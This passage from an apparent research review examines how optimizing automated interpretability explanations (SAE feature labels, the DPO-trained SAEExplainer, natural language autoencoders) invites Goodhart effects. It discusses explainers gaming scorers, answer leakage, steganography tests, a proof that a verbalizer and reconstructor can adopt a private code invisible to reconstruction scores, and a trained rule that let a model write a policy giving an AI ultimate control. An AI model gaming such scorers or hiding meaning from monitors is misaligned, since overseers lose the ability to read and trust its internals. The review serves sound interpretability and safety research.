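An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. It matters that $t^-$ doesn't activate the target, because similar features are often active together. EleutherAI's early experiments with neighbouring features didn't fully account for this. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, and hasn't yet tested the score with a language model. The score can also be gamed, because an explanation could describe only what separates the target from those eight neighbours. Choosing new neighbours for the final test would make this harder.

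### Limits on length

The simplest way to prevent lists is to limit the length of explanations. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain a feature from its direction in the SAE, and limits each explanation to 15 tokens. The "ab" list, with its quotation marks and commas, probably wouldn't fit. But the limit applies to correct lists too, and the easiest way to cover several cases in a few words is to use a vaguer word.

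Short labels are often ambiguous even when nobody optimizes them. McCann analysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in an average of three words each. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, and 82.1% of features shared a label with at least one other. The experts' notes show that features with the same label differ. For example, some "plural nouns" features are active in algebra and others in several languages. McCann argues that selection for detection scores will favour generic labels, and expects automated labels to be at least as repetitive as these. That is plausible because detection barely penalizes breadth, but the experts weren't trying to raise a score, so their labels don't show the effect of optimization.

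McCann also suggests dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the same label. This takes little compute, but changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without adding any information.

Comparing explanations of equal length removes the need for a fixed length limit. If an optimized explanation has 30 words and the original had 10, the fair comparison is with the best unoptimized explanation of about 30 words. Otherwise, a higher score could reflect either a better idea or just the extra words. Boggust and colleagues show that extra length can add little accuracy. They compared two styles of English explanation with a structured language, whose terms can match an exact string, any form of a word, or a whole category such as colours. The English styles had median lengths of 139 and 55 characters, compared with 41 for the structured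 language, at broadly similar accuracy. An English explanation might describe "54" as a year, a time or some other number associated with events, while the structured one just matches "54".

A search can still get around this comparison by fitting more cases into the same space. Comma-separated fragments cover more cases per character than a sentence does. The structured language can also express lists, because it has an "or", and a single broad category takes up very little space.

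A description-length penalty lets an explanation grow only when the extra words pay for themselves. The idea is to minimize the total

$$\text{length of the explanation} + \text{length of a list of its errors},$$

both measured in bits. Suppose each word costs 10 bits and the test has 200 texts. Identifying one wrongly judged text takes about $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, so a clause of five words has to correct at least seven errors to be worth its 50 bits. With only 20 texts, it would have to correct 12. A clause that covers a single odd example never pays for itself.

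The penalty works well only if vague explanations produce errors on the test. Suppose "stop" appears in 1% of random texts. On 100 active and 100 random inactive texts, "the word stop" makes about one error, too few to justify adding a five-word clause about "don't" and "won't". If half of the inactive texts are hard negatives containing "stop", it makes about 50 errors, more than enough to justify the clause. The penalty can also favour generic language itself. If the length measure penalises rare words more, "terms" adds less to the penalty than "Dart".

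### Deleting one clause at a time

A long explanation may contain both a correct rule and accidental additions. One way to separate them is to remove each clause $c$ in turn and rescore the explanation:

$$\Delta_c = S(e) - S(e \text{ without } c).$$

If removing "aty" from the "ab" list doesn't lower the score, "aty" probably doesn't belong. This test needs fresh texts, because a memorized case raises the score on the texts it came from. Even with fresh texts, a small sample may not show whether a case belongs. If a clause covers one of 20 active texts, deleting it changes balanced accuracy by at most 0.025. If none of the texts contains "aty", deleting it changes nothing, whether or not it is correct.

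Writing texts for each clause separately is more informative. *Exploring decomposability of SAE features* uses a similar method, in which ChatGPT splits a feature's concept into five parts and writes three phrases that ought to activate each part. Applying this method to the "ab" list would show whether words that contain "aty" but not "ab" activate the neuron.

Deletion can also give the wrong answer when clauses overlap. If an explanation mentions both "plural nouns" and "words for several things", removing either one barely changes the score, but removing both lowers it sharply. Removing one clause and rescoring before judging the next is safer. A search optimized against this test could merge its special cases into a single clause that covers too much to delete, so evaluators would have to split long clauses before testing them.

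### Filtering out vague terms and comma lists

Meng and colleagues filter explanations by their wording as well as by how well they fit. They wanted to train their model on explanations from Neuronpedia, so they first checked 200 features by hand. For 155 of them, the top activating texts had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the 200) and inaccurate for 22.

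They then used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to filter the explanations in two stages. In the first stage, the model is given up to 12 activating texts, marks which ones the explanation matches, and rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the texts are and how specific the explanation is. To pass, an explanation needs at least 3 on both ratings and must match at least 75% of the texts. Specificity is capped at 2 for labels such as "sentence endings" and for broad lists of unrelated words, so these fail. The second stage uses eight texts and normally requires ratings of at least 4 and seven matches. A comma-separated list can pass only if its items share one specific property. Meng and colleagues inspected 50 of the surviving explanations and found them generally consistent with the texts.

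This filter should remove the most obvious vague labels and lists. But the judge receives only activating texts, so it can't measure how many other texts an explanation fits. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", the explanation "the word stop" sounds specific and matches every activating example, so it could pass easily. A search could also get around the rule about lists by putting a plausible heading in front of unrelated items, such as "terms used in formal settings: verdict, goblet, algorithm". Hard negatives would catch explanations that are too broad, and testing each item separately would help with disguised lists.

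The filter also rejects the correct explanation of a feature with unrelated meanings. For example, "Socrates or Los Angeles" is rejected because it names no single property, even though it fits every activating text. Rejecting such explanations is reasonable when the aim is to collect clean training examples. But if the filter were used as a reward for explaining every feature, it would favour an explanation that invents a connection between the two meanings.

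The judge that grades the finished model is more lenient. It compares the model's explanation with the reference from Neuronpedia, and accepts it if the two are synonyms, overlap strongly, or are directly associated, or if either one includes the other. "Words about time" could therefore count as agreeing with "forever". Even so, before training, the model's answers agreed with the reference for at most 2.5% of features. Meng and colleagues trained their model to reproduce the reference explanations, which didn't directly reward it for exploiting the judge's leniency, but a search that used the judge's verdict as its score would.

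## Training a model to write high-scoring explanations

Selection and revision have to be repeated for every feature. Training changes the explainer so that it can write a high-scoring explanation of a new feature in one attempt. As a result, the scorer used in training can affect explanations that are never scored.

### Three ways to train on a score

The mildest method is imitation, which uses the score only to choose the explanations that serve as training examples. Choi and colleagues distilled the best of 50 descriptions, and Meng and colleagues used Neuronpedia explanations that had passed their filter. On Meng and colleagues' strictest test of new features, the largest model's explanations agreed with the reference 49.2% of the time after 12,000 training examples and 56.1% after 48,000. A model trained this way can copy the mistakes in its examples, but training doesn't reward it for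 finding new ways to score well.

Reinforcement learning trains the explainer to write explanations that score higher. The explainer samples several explanations of a feature, and the scorer grades them. Training then makes above-average explanations more likely and below-average ones less likely, in proportion to how far each score is from the average.

Preference training uses only pairs of explanations, a winner $e_w$ and a loser $e_l$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the version that He and colleagues use, minimizes

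$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(e_w \mid v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid v)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(e_l \mid v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid v)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $v$ is the feature, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the winner more strongly than the frozen copy does. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the copy.

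### How training spreads a quirk

Suppose half of an explainer's outputs contain a stock phrase that adds 0.02 to the score and nothing to quality. Scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.112, as in the best-of-$k$ example. If only one explanation in a pair contains the phrase, that explanation scores higher about 55% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 25 candidates would raise the phrase's frequency from 50% to about 59%.

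DPO can raise it much further. If the phrase wins a fraction $w$ of such pairs and nothing else predicts the winner, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of the phrase by

$$\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value He and colleagues use in their first round, the phrase's frequency rises to 88%, and a second round at their $\beta$ of 0.15 raises it to 97%. A short training run would stop well before that, but it would still raise the frequency for every feature.

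Good habits, such as naming a specific word instead of a topic, spread in the same way as habits that exploit the scorer's quirks. Luck with particular texts mostly averages out, as it did for the distilled explainer that Choi and colleagues trained. Scores that hold up on new features and new texts are therefore weak evidence about whether a trained explainer has learned the scorer's quirks.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, saw a similar habit spread in the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. They added hints to questions, such as a professor's opinion, and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the answer would have been without the hint. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, which Hase and Potts interpret as training reinforcing a tendency for longer reasoning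 to score better. When they used the same reward but rewrote the reasoning that failed and trained on the corrected versions, the average length stayed about the same, at 133 words. This method also worked better than reinforcement learning on unfamiliar kinds of hint, scoring 81% against about 67% on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. The side effects therefore depend on the training method as well as the reward.

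### How SAEExplainer learns

SAEExplainer doesn't read any example texts. He and colleagues give it the feature's direction $v$, which is the column of $W_d$ that the SAE uses to rebuild the model's activations. They add this vector to the explainer's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in the prompt:

$$h' = h + \frac{\|h\|}{\|v\|}\,v.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as $h$. The explainer starts out as the chat version of the model it will explain, so the vectors have the same dimension.

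For each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues first trained the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations of 10,000 features. They then sampled six explanations for each of 5,000 other features. They rewarded each explanation according to the feature's highest activation on four texts generated from that explanation, each 15 to 30 words long.

He et al. excluded a feature from the training pairs if even its best explanation failed to reach a minimum activation, or if its best and worst scores differed by less than 10% of the best. This keeps the model from learning meaningless preferences, but it also means that preference training skips the features that are hardest to activate.

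The loser in each pair is the highest-scoring explanation that scored at least 15% below the winner. If the six scores were 40, 37, 33, 20, 5 and 0, the pair would be 40 and 33. The explainer has to learn what separates a good explanation from a fairly good one, although a gap of that size could also come from chance on a single text.

For the second round of DPO, the updated explainer usually wrote new explanations of the same features. He et al. tested the result on 300 unseen features per layer.

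### Which measures improved

He and colleagues evaluated the explanations with several measures, some much closer to the reward than others. The average activation of five generated texts is nearly the same as the reward. Generative accuracy, a measure from Han and colleagues, is also close. He and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for it to limit overfitting, but both prompts call for short texts that clearly express the explanation.

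The input and output scores come from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025). For the input score, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The explanation passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.

The output score differs most from the reward, because it depends on how the feature changes what the model writes. The researchers amplify the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", and repeat this for each of two random features. A judge picks which of the three sets of continuations best fits the explanation, so guessing would score 33%. A feature can be active on text about one topic and promote text about another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one that is active on text about business competition and promotes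 the idea of war, as in "trade war".

The table compares SAEExplainer's explanations with those that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia. The first three columns of figures are for the first tested layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the last two give SAEExplainer's lead averaged across all six tested layers.

| Measure, closest to the reward first | GPT-5 | Claude | SAEExplainer | Average lead over GPT-5 | Average lead over Claude |
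|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 26.22 | 24.68 | 28.72 | 13% | 15% |
| Generative accuracy (%) | 38.87 | 40.00 | 46.13 | 8.1 points | 5.6 points |
| Input score (%) | 77.00 | 71.33 | 77.33 | 2.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Output score (%) | 63.33 | 63.33 | 71.00 | 4.6 points | 4.9 points |

SAEExplainer's lead does not consistently shrink as the measures get further from its reward. It should have shrunk if training had only taught the model to raise that reward. On the Gemma layer, its lead over GPT-5 is 7.26 points on generative accuracy, 0.33 points on the input score (one feature out of 300), and 7.67 points on the output score (23 features). Against Claude, its average leads on the three percentage measures are about equal.

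The tiny lead on the input score is weak evidence of a Goodhart effect, because that score is a lenient test. Its prompt specifies low-activation sentences that are "completely unrelated" to the explanation. Those sentences rarely activate the feature, so an explanation usually passes if just one of the other five does, and it gets no extra credit if all five do.

SAEExplainer might also have an advantage on the output score that is unrelated to the reward. It receives the feature's direction, which the SAE adds to the model's activations whenever the feature is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on a feature's direction did better on the output score than those based on activating texts.

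Results by training round suggest that the reward helped too. On a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of DPO raised generative accuracy by 26%, the input score by 20.33 points and the output score by 5 points. The second round raised all three again, bringing the output score to 76.00. The explainer already had access to the direction before DPO, but its output score after imitation alone must therefore have been below 71. GPT-5's explanations scored 70, so most of SAEExplainer's six-point lead on that layer came from DPO. The lead is uncertain (p = 0.058).

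The explanations also changed between rounds. For one feature, the explainer first wrote "HTML tags and their attributes", then described the opening tag of a table footnote. Neither explanation produced any successful texts. After the second round, it described the tags for superscript, and every text succeeded.

The table lacks an important measure of how much of a feature's ordinary activity the explanations leave out. Han et al. reported such a measure, a simulation score on held-out texts, alongside generative accuracy, and their gains on it were much smaller. He et al. adopted only generative accuracy.

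### More candidates, lower output scores

He and colleagues also trained three versions of the explainer for another Gemma layer, using 2, 6 or 10 candidate explanations per feature. With more candidates, the winners have higher rewards, so the optimization is stronger. Generative accuracy rose and the output score fell with each increase. They conclude that optimizing strictly for activation "inherently imposes a penalty on broad semantic fidelity", and suggest that explanations with the highest activations cover a narrower meaning.

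This is the pattern expected from a Goodhart effect, and the comparison is one of the few that vary how strongly feature explanations are optimized. The evidence is still thin, because three random numbers would come out in descending order one time in six. On another layer, four runs that differed only in their random seed had output scores from 67 to 71, so a drop of a few points could be chance. He and colleagues chose six candidates as the best compromise and describe the results as fairly stable overall.

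### The Dart explanation

SAEExplainer's full explanation of the Dart feature names the language, its "dart:core" library, the file "package:flutter/foundation.dart", the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". The text that raised the activation record from 80.589 to 135.54 contains all of these names in one sentence of about 20 words.

He and colleagues argue that the explanation identifies exactly what triggers the feature. They think the new record confirms that their method can go beyond the existing data.

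The explanation could also be instructions for writing an unusual text. The recorded maximum comes from a limited collection of texts, and few sentences contain so many Dart terms. If each term adds to the activation, a sentence that combines them could exceed the recorded maximum even if most of the feature's ordinary activity comes from other text. The comparison is also uneven because the explanation has more detail, with 30 words to Neuronpedia's 11.

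He et al. describe a second case, a Llama feature with a recorded maximum activation of 2.969, which SAEExplainer explained as film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles reached 12.44, but the sentence can't show whether the feature needs a film title or just the word "Hates", because it contains three of each. GPT-5 explained the feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", and the text written for that explanation produced no activation. He et al. call GPT-5's explanation a spurious concept, but "hates" is such a verb, so the explanation may be too broad rather than spurious.

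Two tests on ordinary text could distinguish between the two readings of the Dart result. The first is to sample texts from the feature's whole range of activations and count how many are about Dart. The second is to measure the feature on plain Dart code without the listed names, and on JavaScript code that handles delayed results in a similar way. If Dart is the precise trigger, most of the activating texts should involve Dart, and the plain Dart code should activate the feature much more than the JavaScript. If the explanation is mainly a recipe, many activating texts should be about something else, and the plain Dart code should have a weak effect.

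Testing each name separately would show which parts of the explanation matter. If "dart:core" alone produced nearly the whole activation, "Zone" and "Future" would add little. He et al. don't report these tests for the feature.

### What a maximum-activation reward leaves unpunished

A maximum ignores failed texts. If an explanation leads to an activating text with probability $p$, at least one of four texts activates the feature with probability

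$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

If an explanation works only a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one of four texts works is 68%. An explanation could even list four guesses and earn the full reward if the language model wrote one text for each guess and one guess was right. Its generative accuracy would still be low, since only about a quarter of the new sentences would work.

Like other generation scores, neither measure penalizes omissions, and a broad explanation loses out only if the texts written from it miss the trigger.

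The reward also favours whatever activates the feature most strongly, which may not be typical of the feature. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports a related problem in which the top-activating texts were often so similar that the explainer reading them described their shared wording. Adding randomly chosen activating texts encouraged it to describe the feature's more general function. Rewarding the highest activation could recreate the bias towards literal wording, even in an explainer that reads no texts.

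He and colleagues do present evidence that their explanations are specific. On texts that shouldn't activate the feature, the average activation for the first Gemma layer was 0.47 for SAEExplainer and 0.55 for GPT-5. But these texts were again the "completely unrelated" sentences, and a sentence about gardening can't show whether the Dart explanation should have covered other programming languages.

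A test of similarity between explanations is more informative. He and colleagues took 2,000 Llama features, found the 10% of pairs whose directions were least alike, and checked how many of those pairs had explanations among the 10% most alike. The share was 15.92% for Neuronpedia, 6.66% for Claude and 3.74% for SAEExplainer. It would be about 10% if the similarity of explanations were unrelated to the similarity of directions. SAEExplainer therefore doesn't seem to have reduced its explanations to a few stock phrases, which is the main danger if training spreads a quirk. But it receives the directions as input, so its explanations could differ between features without being correct.

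The strongest evidence comes from a test in which three people each read explanations of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. One was a real text with high activation, and the other had zero activation. They chose correctly for 43.67 features on average with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.67 with Claude's, 37.33 with GPT's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would give 25. SAEExplainer's lead over Claude is small enough to be chance, but its lead over Neuronpedia's default explanations, which it first learned to imitate, is large. Preference training evidently taught it something that helps people recognize activating texts. Because the real texts all had high activations, the test doesn't show whether the explanations also cover weaker activations.

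### Simulator rewards and leaked answers

Rewarding explanations that help a simulator creates different loopholes. The clearest examples come from models that explain their own behaviour, not from feature explanations.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained models to answer multiple-choice questions and explain their answers. A simulator then tried to predict the model's answer $\hat{y}$ from the question $x$ and the explanation $\hat{e}$. The easiest way to help it is to state the answer in the explanation. For one model on commonsense questions, the explanation alone gave away the answer 85.58% of the time, even before any optimization for the simulator. Hase and colleagues therefore used an objective that penalized leaks:

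$$\alpha \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e}).$$

The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator when it also has the question, and the second penalizes explanations that reveal the answer when the simulator doesn't have the question.

Leakage fell to 75.21%, and the simulator's accuracy fell from 92.31% to 87.68%. Hase and colleagues also measured how much the explanations improved the simulator's predictions, giving equal weight to leaking and non-leaking explanations. That measure rose from −1.31 to 3.08 points, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Only one of four such comparisons was significant. Anyone who relied on the simulator's raw accuracy would have preferred the version that leaked more. Human ratings might not have helped either, since leakage was the strongest predictor of how highly people rated an explanation.

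A feature explanation can describe regularities in the test, such as how many marks the active texts usually have, even though it can't state the answers for texts the scorer draws later.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies a reward of this kind to a model's rules about when it refuses requests. The model writes a rule of two or three sentences describing how it handles a category of requests, and separately responds to a request from that category. Eight copies of a language model, prompted with different ethical outlooks, judge whether the response follows the rule. Reinforcement learning then makes rules with above-average ratings more likely.

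With a simpler setup, the rules often became general principles such as "be safe", which are hard to contradict and useless for predicting behaviour. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for concrete criteria and used judges with conflicting outlooks.

The rules then became specific, but sometimes about the wrong things. For requests about AI identity and control, one trained rule prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems and descriptions of suicide methods. The model then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. All eight judges accepted this as consistent with the rule, although they had been instructed to reject any rule on a different topic from the request.

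Pres and colleagues also tested the rules with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played no part in the reward. Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse if the rules were correct. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because they had used part of this test to choose their training settings. A high score also doesn't show that a rule identifies where refusals begin, because a rule about severe harms leads to requests that almost any safety-trained model would refuse. Generation scores for features have the same weakness.

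A second test used 400 borderline requests that Gemini wrote without reading the rules. The trained rules closed 81% of the gap between Gemini's accuracy without a rule and perfect accuracy, whereas the original rules made its predictions slightly worse. The trained rules, though narrow, therefore contained useful information, probably that the model complied with most requests short of severe harm.

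The method had trouble with Qwen3-8B, a more permissive model. When a model complies with every request in the training data, a vague rule can score as well as a precise one because there are no refusals to test it against. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests from both sides of the boundary between compliance and refusal. A reward for feature explanations could similarly include texts that fall just outside the explanation, as DAFI's input score does, and decrease when those texts activate the feature.

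## Training the explainer and its scorer together

He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer with a fixed reward. In natural language autoencoders (NLAs), training also updates the scorer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model, the scorer, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The first model's reward depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

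An NLA writes a new explanation for each token, and it explains the model's whole activation vector at that token rather than a single feature. Results from NLAs therefore don't transfer directly to feature explanations, but they are the fullest record of how reinforcement learning changes explanations. Several groups have saved NLAs at many points in training and measured how informative, accurate and readable the text was at each one, whereas He and colleagues compared only two rounds of preference training.

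### How an NLA learns

The verbalizer, which writes the explanations, is a copy of the model under study. It receives the activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and outputs a vector $R(z)$. With all activations scaled to length 1, training minimizes the average squared error:

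$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average every time.

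Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true or even readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that two other design choices keep it in fluent English. One is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a model would probably be attending to when it predicts the next word. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. The other is a penalty for drifting away from the way the verbalizer wrote after the warm start. If $V$ is the current verbalizer and $V_0$ is the version from just after the warm start, reinforcement learning maximizes

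$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(V \,\|\, V_0),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### What improved and what got worse

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

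The explanations also became more informative. On five tests, a judge used the explanations to answer questions about things the activation probably encodes, such as properties of the text. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA rose from 83% to 86%.

NLAs have also helped find real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

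Writing quality, however, declined steadily. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. This is a clear Goodhart effect, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how many runs failed or how high the FVE got. The decline in the warm-started runs may be partly avoidable. Their reward used the logarithm of the error, and in informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

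A verbalizer could also earn its reward by copying the text that produced the activation, and the explanations did sometimes quote it word for word. An explanation has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't copy all of a longer text, but even a short quotation can earn much of the reward. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that read only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. When they let a verbalizer read the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, its explanations contained quotations averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Its FVE was about 0.8, and much of that could have come from the quotations.

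Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for steganography, or hidden messages. They shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them, and translated them into French, then passed the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. It fell much further when they condensed an explanation to two or three sentences or removed contradictory statements, and these drops may have grown late in training. But both edits delete information, so a lower FVE is expected even without a hidden code.

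### Do false claims become more common?

Explanations from NLAs contain many false statements. Given a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, an NLA might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose.

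| | NLAs for Claude models | NLAs for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Models explained | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Apertus 1.5 8B |
| Author of the warm-start summaries | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Length of training | Different for each model | 1,600 updates |
| Final FVE | 0.6 to 0.8 | About 0.75 |
| What counts as an error | A verifiably false claim about the text | A claim that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
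| Change during training | Roughly flat | A rise of up to 11 percentage points |

The two findings are compatible. The open models are probably much smaller than the Claude models, their warm-start summaries came from a different author, and the second study used a broader definition of an error. A rise of a few points could also look flat on a noisy graph. Lek and colleagues cite other work in which claims became less plausible during training, so the rise probably isn't specific to their runs. The obvious way to settle the question would be to apply the same judge and the same definition to both sets of NLAs, but nobody has done this.

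Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between the FVE and an index of errors. These figures make the case look stronger than it is, because the index averages unsupported claims with writing defects, and the writing gets worse in both studies. Two quantities that both rise during training also tend to correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

Reconstruction could plausibly tolerate false claims, and sometimes reward them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but that removing a false claim hurt more if it was related to the text. For example, a claim that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still gives the reconstructor the correct dynasty.

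An example from Lek and colleagues may show the same thing. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA gave it as Kristopher Ellis, the last name as "Scott Gellell", and the full name as "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong and contradict each other, but they sound a little like Grizzell, which might be enough to help the reconstructor.

### A reward for ruling things out

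Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward also misses some useful information. Many different activations can lead to the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to make a single guess. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that lead to explanation $z$, the smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|_2.$$

Anything in the explanation that leaves this average unchanged therefore does not improve the score. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the lowest possible error remains 2.

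Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a hint as well as the explanation. The hint is a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the reconstructor tries to work out what the noise was. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the explanation makes this easier, added up over many noise levels. If the true direction is right and the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" now settles the matter and earns a reward.

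The table compares the two rewards late in training. Lek and colleagues chose the checkpoint for each row by how useful its explanations were rather than by how few errors they contained.

| Model and reward | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, usual reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
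| Gemma, usual reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, usual reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer errors on all three models at similar accuracy, so making explanations more informative doesn't have to increase errors. It did slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, by 2.0 points on Qwen and 4.0 on Apertus.

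It is less clear why the new reward helps. It doesn't check whether claims are true either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it could still reward unsupported wording. They also changed how the reconstructor works and scored explanations with a running average of its recent versions, so these changes may explain part of the improvement. Most of the claims the judge checked were still unsupported or contradicted.

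### Longer training can make explanations less useful

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble auditing a model. They trained twelve NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations each, using four training recipes with three random seeds per recipe and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$.

One test used 996 prose excerpts written between 1700 and 1920. A judge read only the NLA's explanations and tried to tell which of three periods each excerpt came from. Another test used 4,913 maths problems that Qwen had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The judge checked whether any of five explanations mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Other tests checked whether the explanations revealed a secret word that Qwen had learned to conceal, or a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations.

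Scores on every test improved dramatically in the first 100 iterations, but then they diverged:

- **Secret words and injected concepts:** scores kept improving for most of the training.
- **A blog author's age, and whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer:** scores stayed about the same.
- **Historical period and maths methods:** scores declined, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising.

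The last pair rose and then fell, as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments on chatbot answers. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because the explanations have at most 150 tokens, details that help reconstruction push out details that an auditor would care about more, but they didn't test this directly. A simpler possible cause of the flat scores is that the activations contain little more information about those questions.

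The decline is an average over all twelve runs, including the nine that used modified recipes. The uncertainty bands come from resampling the test items, so they don't show how much the decline varied from run to run.

Lek and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came early in training. They asked a judge two-option questions about a text, such as who lent whom a book, and showed it only an explanation. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance. With explanations from after the warm start, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the model. Further training raised this to between 0.68 and 0.82, but the gains levelled off after about 200 of the 1,600 updates. Most of the remaining training raised the FVE without making the explanations more useful on this test.

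Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach by having Claude Opus 4.8 rate each explanation's accuracy and adding the rating to the reward. Penalizing false claims throughout training made them less frequent but also made the explanations vague. For example, when a text mentioned Cornell gift cards and a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalized NLA's explanation was harder to fault but much less informative, describing an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

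Applying the accuracy reward only during a final 50 iterations worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was on injected concepts. The judge's average vagueness rating still rose from 3.2 to 3.6, even though the judge was told to give vague statements almost no credit when scoring accuracy.

### Private codes

Training the scorer alongside the explainer creates a problem that a fixed scorer doesn't have. Suppose the verbalizer starts writing "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the reconstructor learns to swap them back. The reconstruction is as good as before, but a human reader is now wrong about every cat and dog. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves this for any reversible rewriting $\sigma$ of the text. If the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

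$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

The combined system is unchanged, so no reconstruction score can detect the switch.

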